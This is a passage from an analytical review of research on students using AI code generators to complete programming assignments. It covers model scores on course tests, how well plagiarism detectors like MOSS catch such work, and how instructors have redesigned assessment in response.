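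This was a reasonable case in January 2022, because GPT-J often failed and most of its usable programs needed repairs. VentureBeat reported that Biderman had found no evidence of students using GPT-J to cheat, although the study involved no students and was not designed to detect cheating. ChatGPT's release that November settled the question, since any student could then discover the same thing by entering a homework assignment.

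A warning may not have been enough to change how instructors taught. Around 2021, a colleague suggested that Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, try GPT-3 on his course's reading quizzes. Kästner (2026) recalls in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments* that the answers were good enough to pass, but he changed nothing at the time.

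Biderman and Raff added that they needed an open model to check whether GPT-J had memorized its solutions. This is a good reason to study GPT-J, though it has little to do with whether to publish. The check required open training data, which many downloadable models lack. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the training data for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so outsiders cannot repeat the check on the models that students now use.

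### From beginners' exercises to advanced courses

The remark about advanced courses applied only to GPT-J, and stronger models already existed. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of Codex on two introductory Python exams. Codex scored 78.5% and 78.0%, which would have placed it 17th among 71 students. *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a later OpenAI model on 599 exercises from three introductory and intermediate Python courses. The model failed all three courses, with overall scores of 56.1%, 67.9% and 67.3%.

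The situation had changed by 2026. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) tested the five AI systems that students on a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu used most. Four were free versions, and the university paid for the fifth, Microsoft's Copilot. They pasted in three versions of each programming test and a selection of exam questions, all in Estonian. They graded only the first response, by the same rules as for students, so a program that did not compile got zero.

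| Average score | Maximum | Students | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini | Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming test 1 | 16 | 14.61 | 15.75 | 15.75 | 16 | 10.67 | 16 |
| Programming test 2 | 16 | 13.39 | 15 | 15.67 | 16 | 16 | 10.67 |
| Final exam | 33 | 26.90 | 31.01 | 29.50 | 30.73 | 29.49 | 30.95 |

Each of the two low averages comes from one program that did not compile. Copilot's had a badly written quotation mark, and Claude's lacked an import statement. Even the student Biderman and Raff imagined would have added the import in a minute or two. The other 28 programs scored at least 15 out of 16. GPT-J, by comparison, rarely wrote a program that needed no correction, even though its exercises were much easier.

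The systems did less well on short questions about concepts, such as what an abstract class may contain, and none of them reached the top tenth of students on the exam. These results come from a first-year course, whereas Kästner teaches an upper-level course, with 100 to 170 students, on building software around machine-learning models. He writes that AI agents could do all of its assignments. This is his judgement, not a test result, but he wrote the assignments and knows how his staff grade them. There is no longer much reason to expect that a student who relies on AI will get stuck in the next course because the models can't do the work.

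### Supervised exams as a check

Exams have remained more reliable. Racovan and colleagues compared Argus results with supervised exam scores at Purdue. Students flagged by staff on one assignment averaged 69.4% on the exams, about four points below students with no flags, while those flagged on eight or more averaged 54.4%. In 2026, students who left the course after the first midterm also had higher Argus scores than those who stayed, 19.5 against 11.4. These results fit Biderman and Raff's expectation that students who depended on AI would run into trouble, although struggling students may turn to AI more often.

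However, an in-person exam doesn't help in a course taught entirely online. This is a gap in the argument, because Biderman and Raff open their paper with the boom in online education during the pandemic.

*An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) describes what can happen when exams are unsupervised. Roberto Serrano gave his advanced mathematical economics class at Brown University a take-home midterm for the first time. The average was 96, compared with the 60s to 80s in earlier years, and nearly half the class got full marks. ChatGPT and many students gave an oddly convoluted solution to one problem. Even supervised exams now need more care, because students can buy ordinary-looking calculators with cameras.

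Some universities have moved more work into the classroom. Stanford, which runs MOSS, will have first-year students in its civic and liberal education programme take reading quizzes in class and write essays by hand, according to The College Fix's *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026). Students had suggested ways to be judged on what they know.

Biderman and Raff did not discuss the drawbacks of relying on exams. Kästner points out that research on learning supports frequent, low-stakes work with feedback, the kind of work that AI undermines. When he was a student in Germany, a single exam often decided the whole grade, and he recalls failure and drop-out rates of 50% to 80%.

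### Would new questions help?

Biderman and Raff claimed that writing new questions would not stop students from using GPT-J to cheat. Their search of the training data only weakly supported this claim, but Kästner's later experience is consistent with it. He redid most of his assignments and still gave up on written answers. He saw no way to explain to students what a good answer should contain without giving a language model the same guidance.

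A teacher could instead set questions that models answer badly. Denny and colleagues report that Codex often failed questions that banned a particular language feature. But such weaknesses don't last. At Tartu in 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot wrongly answered every question about stacks (lists in which the last item added is the first removed). A year later, Lepp and Kaimre found that all five systems handled the questions on data structures well, apart from one error by Gemini. Questions that required interpreting a picture were still hard in 2026, and were the only ones on which any system scored zero.

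### Teaching with model-written code

Biderman and Raff suggested an assignment in which students use GPT-J to generate several solutions, rank them by readability, and describe the errors. Students would practise reviewing and debugging code, and the class could agree on when using a model is acceptable. They left the idea for future work. Biderman similarly told VentureBeat that new assessments might have students debug AI-generated solutions.

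The idea made good sense for GPT-J, because the model was poor at reviewing code. In one output it wrote a correct BMI program, presented it as broken in the style of a forum post, and then offered a "fix" that did the same thing. But the model that Savelka and colleagues tested a year later could correct some of its own programs using an automatic grader's feedback. A debugging exercise done at home is now probably as easy to hand to a model as the original assignment.

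Some courses have adopted the proposed way of teaching. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) describes a problem-solving course at an American research university where students evaluate how reliable language models are and must understand, explain and acknowledge any AI-generated part of their work. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025), Vadaparty, Padala and colleagues report redesigning a first programming course around such tools. Exam results were similar to those of earlier classes taught without the tools. Most students found the tools helpful, but some worried about relying on them too much. Earlier classes are an imperfect control group, so this is only modest evidence that the tools did no harm.

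Kästner has gone further and allows AI for everything except exams, without attribution. After each assignment, every student answers questions about it in a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant. The conversation counts for 20% of the assignment's points, and students who fail can try again without penalty. With 100 to 170 students, each round takes 25 to 43 hours of staff time. Dickey also interviews students in his competitive programming course, because those who cannot explain their solution or reproduce its main parts may not have written it. He warns that interviews are impractical in very large classes without enough qualified staff.

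Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, now gives credit for handing homework in on time rather than for correct answers, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*. Borcherds argues that grading for correctness encourages students to use AI and penalizes honest students, but admits that his solution is "not a very good system". Greenwood also cites Cornell research in which 9% of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities said they had used generative AI to cheat. The true share may well be higher, since students have reasons not to admit cheating.

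Biderman and Raff suspected that many of the best solutions would be non-technical, and these courses support that view. Even Racovan and colleagues, who built a detector, write that the question is now how course design and policy should respond to students' use of capable coding assistants.

### Watermarking and detection

In their conclusion, Biderman and Raff also call for work on watermarking and detection, but they don't propose a method. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognize it later. Watermarking is hard to enforce with GPT-J because anyone can download the model and run it without the watermark. Beginners' exercises are also hard to watermark, since a ten-line program has few places to hide a pattern.

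American universities are avoiding AI detectors, according to Chopra (2026) in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*. Some Chinese universities bar students from defending a thesis if a detector estimates that more than a set share of it is AI-written. Guangming Online's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses, questions arise* (2026) reports that detectors have rated passages by Lu Xun, who died in 1936, as more than 80% AI-generated.

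Wang Feng of East China Normal University, one of the scholars quoted, points out that a plagiarism check identifies the source of an overlap, which an AI detector cannot do. These tools assess prose, but the point applies equally to code. A teacher who gets a match from MOSS can put two programs side by side and ask the student about them, while a percentage from a detector gives them much less to discuss.

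### The press and hiring tests

VentureBeat's article extended the question from classrooms to recruitment, where many technology companies give applicants a programming test. It quotes Biderman but not Raff. She did not blame MOSS, which she said "was developed long before things like GPT were a possibility", and she urged people to prepare for AI that could do more than introductory assignments.

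The article made GPT-J look more capable than it was. Its first example task was the miles-to-kilometres table, the only exercise on which GPT-J never succeeded, and it omitted the fact that more than half the outputs contained no code. Georgia Tech's notice about the coverage widened the claim from MOSS to "plagiarism detectors" in general.

The three people from industry in the article worked for companies that sold programming tests or ran testing platforms, so they had an interest in sounding unworried. Rick Brownlow, chief executive of Geektastic, had seen no evidence of applicants cheating with AI. He conceded that an original AI solution would be as hard to spot as help from a friend who works at Google, but said applicants usually have to explain their code, as Kästner and Dickey now ask students to do.

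Jake Hoffner, chief executive of Qualified.io, said his company looked for signs such as pasted code and minimal editing, and Argus later used similar evidence. Hoffner expected programmers to spend more of their time directing machines, and tests to move towards unfamiliar problems where AI would have little existing code to learn from. His prediction about tests looks doubtful now that models do so well on university assignments, though those assignments are more familiar than the problems he had in mind.

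Nis Frome of Coderbyte was more concerned that strict checks would drive away honest applicants. He had "little doubt" that some people had already tried GPT-J or GitHub Copilot on his company's tests, but offered no evidence.

### How other researchers cite the study

Denny and colleagues cite the study as evidence that common plagiarism tools are "often ineffective against AI-generated solutions". That conclusion is broad for a study of one tool, one model and 31 short programs, though later work with ChatGPT partly supports it. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023), a study of beginners using GitHub's Copilot, also cites Biderman and Raff for the claim that AI-generated code is diverse and gets past standard tools. The two citing papers share several authors, including Denny and Prather, so they are not really independent endorsements. A later review,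 *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025), also lists the study in its references.

Two other citations misdescribe the experiment. Biderman and Raff edited the programs to fix errors, but Savelka and colleagues write of "code alterations bypassing MOSS detection", which sounds as if the edits were meant to disguise them. Dickey rightly credits Biderman and Raff with noticing the problem before ChatGPT, but also says they showed that "students using GPT-J could evade MOSS detection", although no students took part.

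In all these passages, the researchers take the result as given and do not discuss how poorly MOSS separated copies from independent work on the same exercises. Racovan and colleagues make the same case against similarity tools without citing Biderman and Raff. They rely on studies of newer models, including Taylor and colleagues' 2023 test of ChatGPT.
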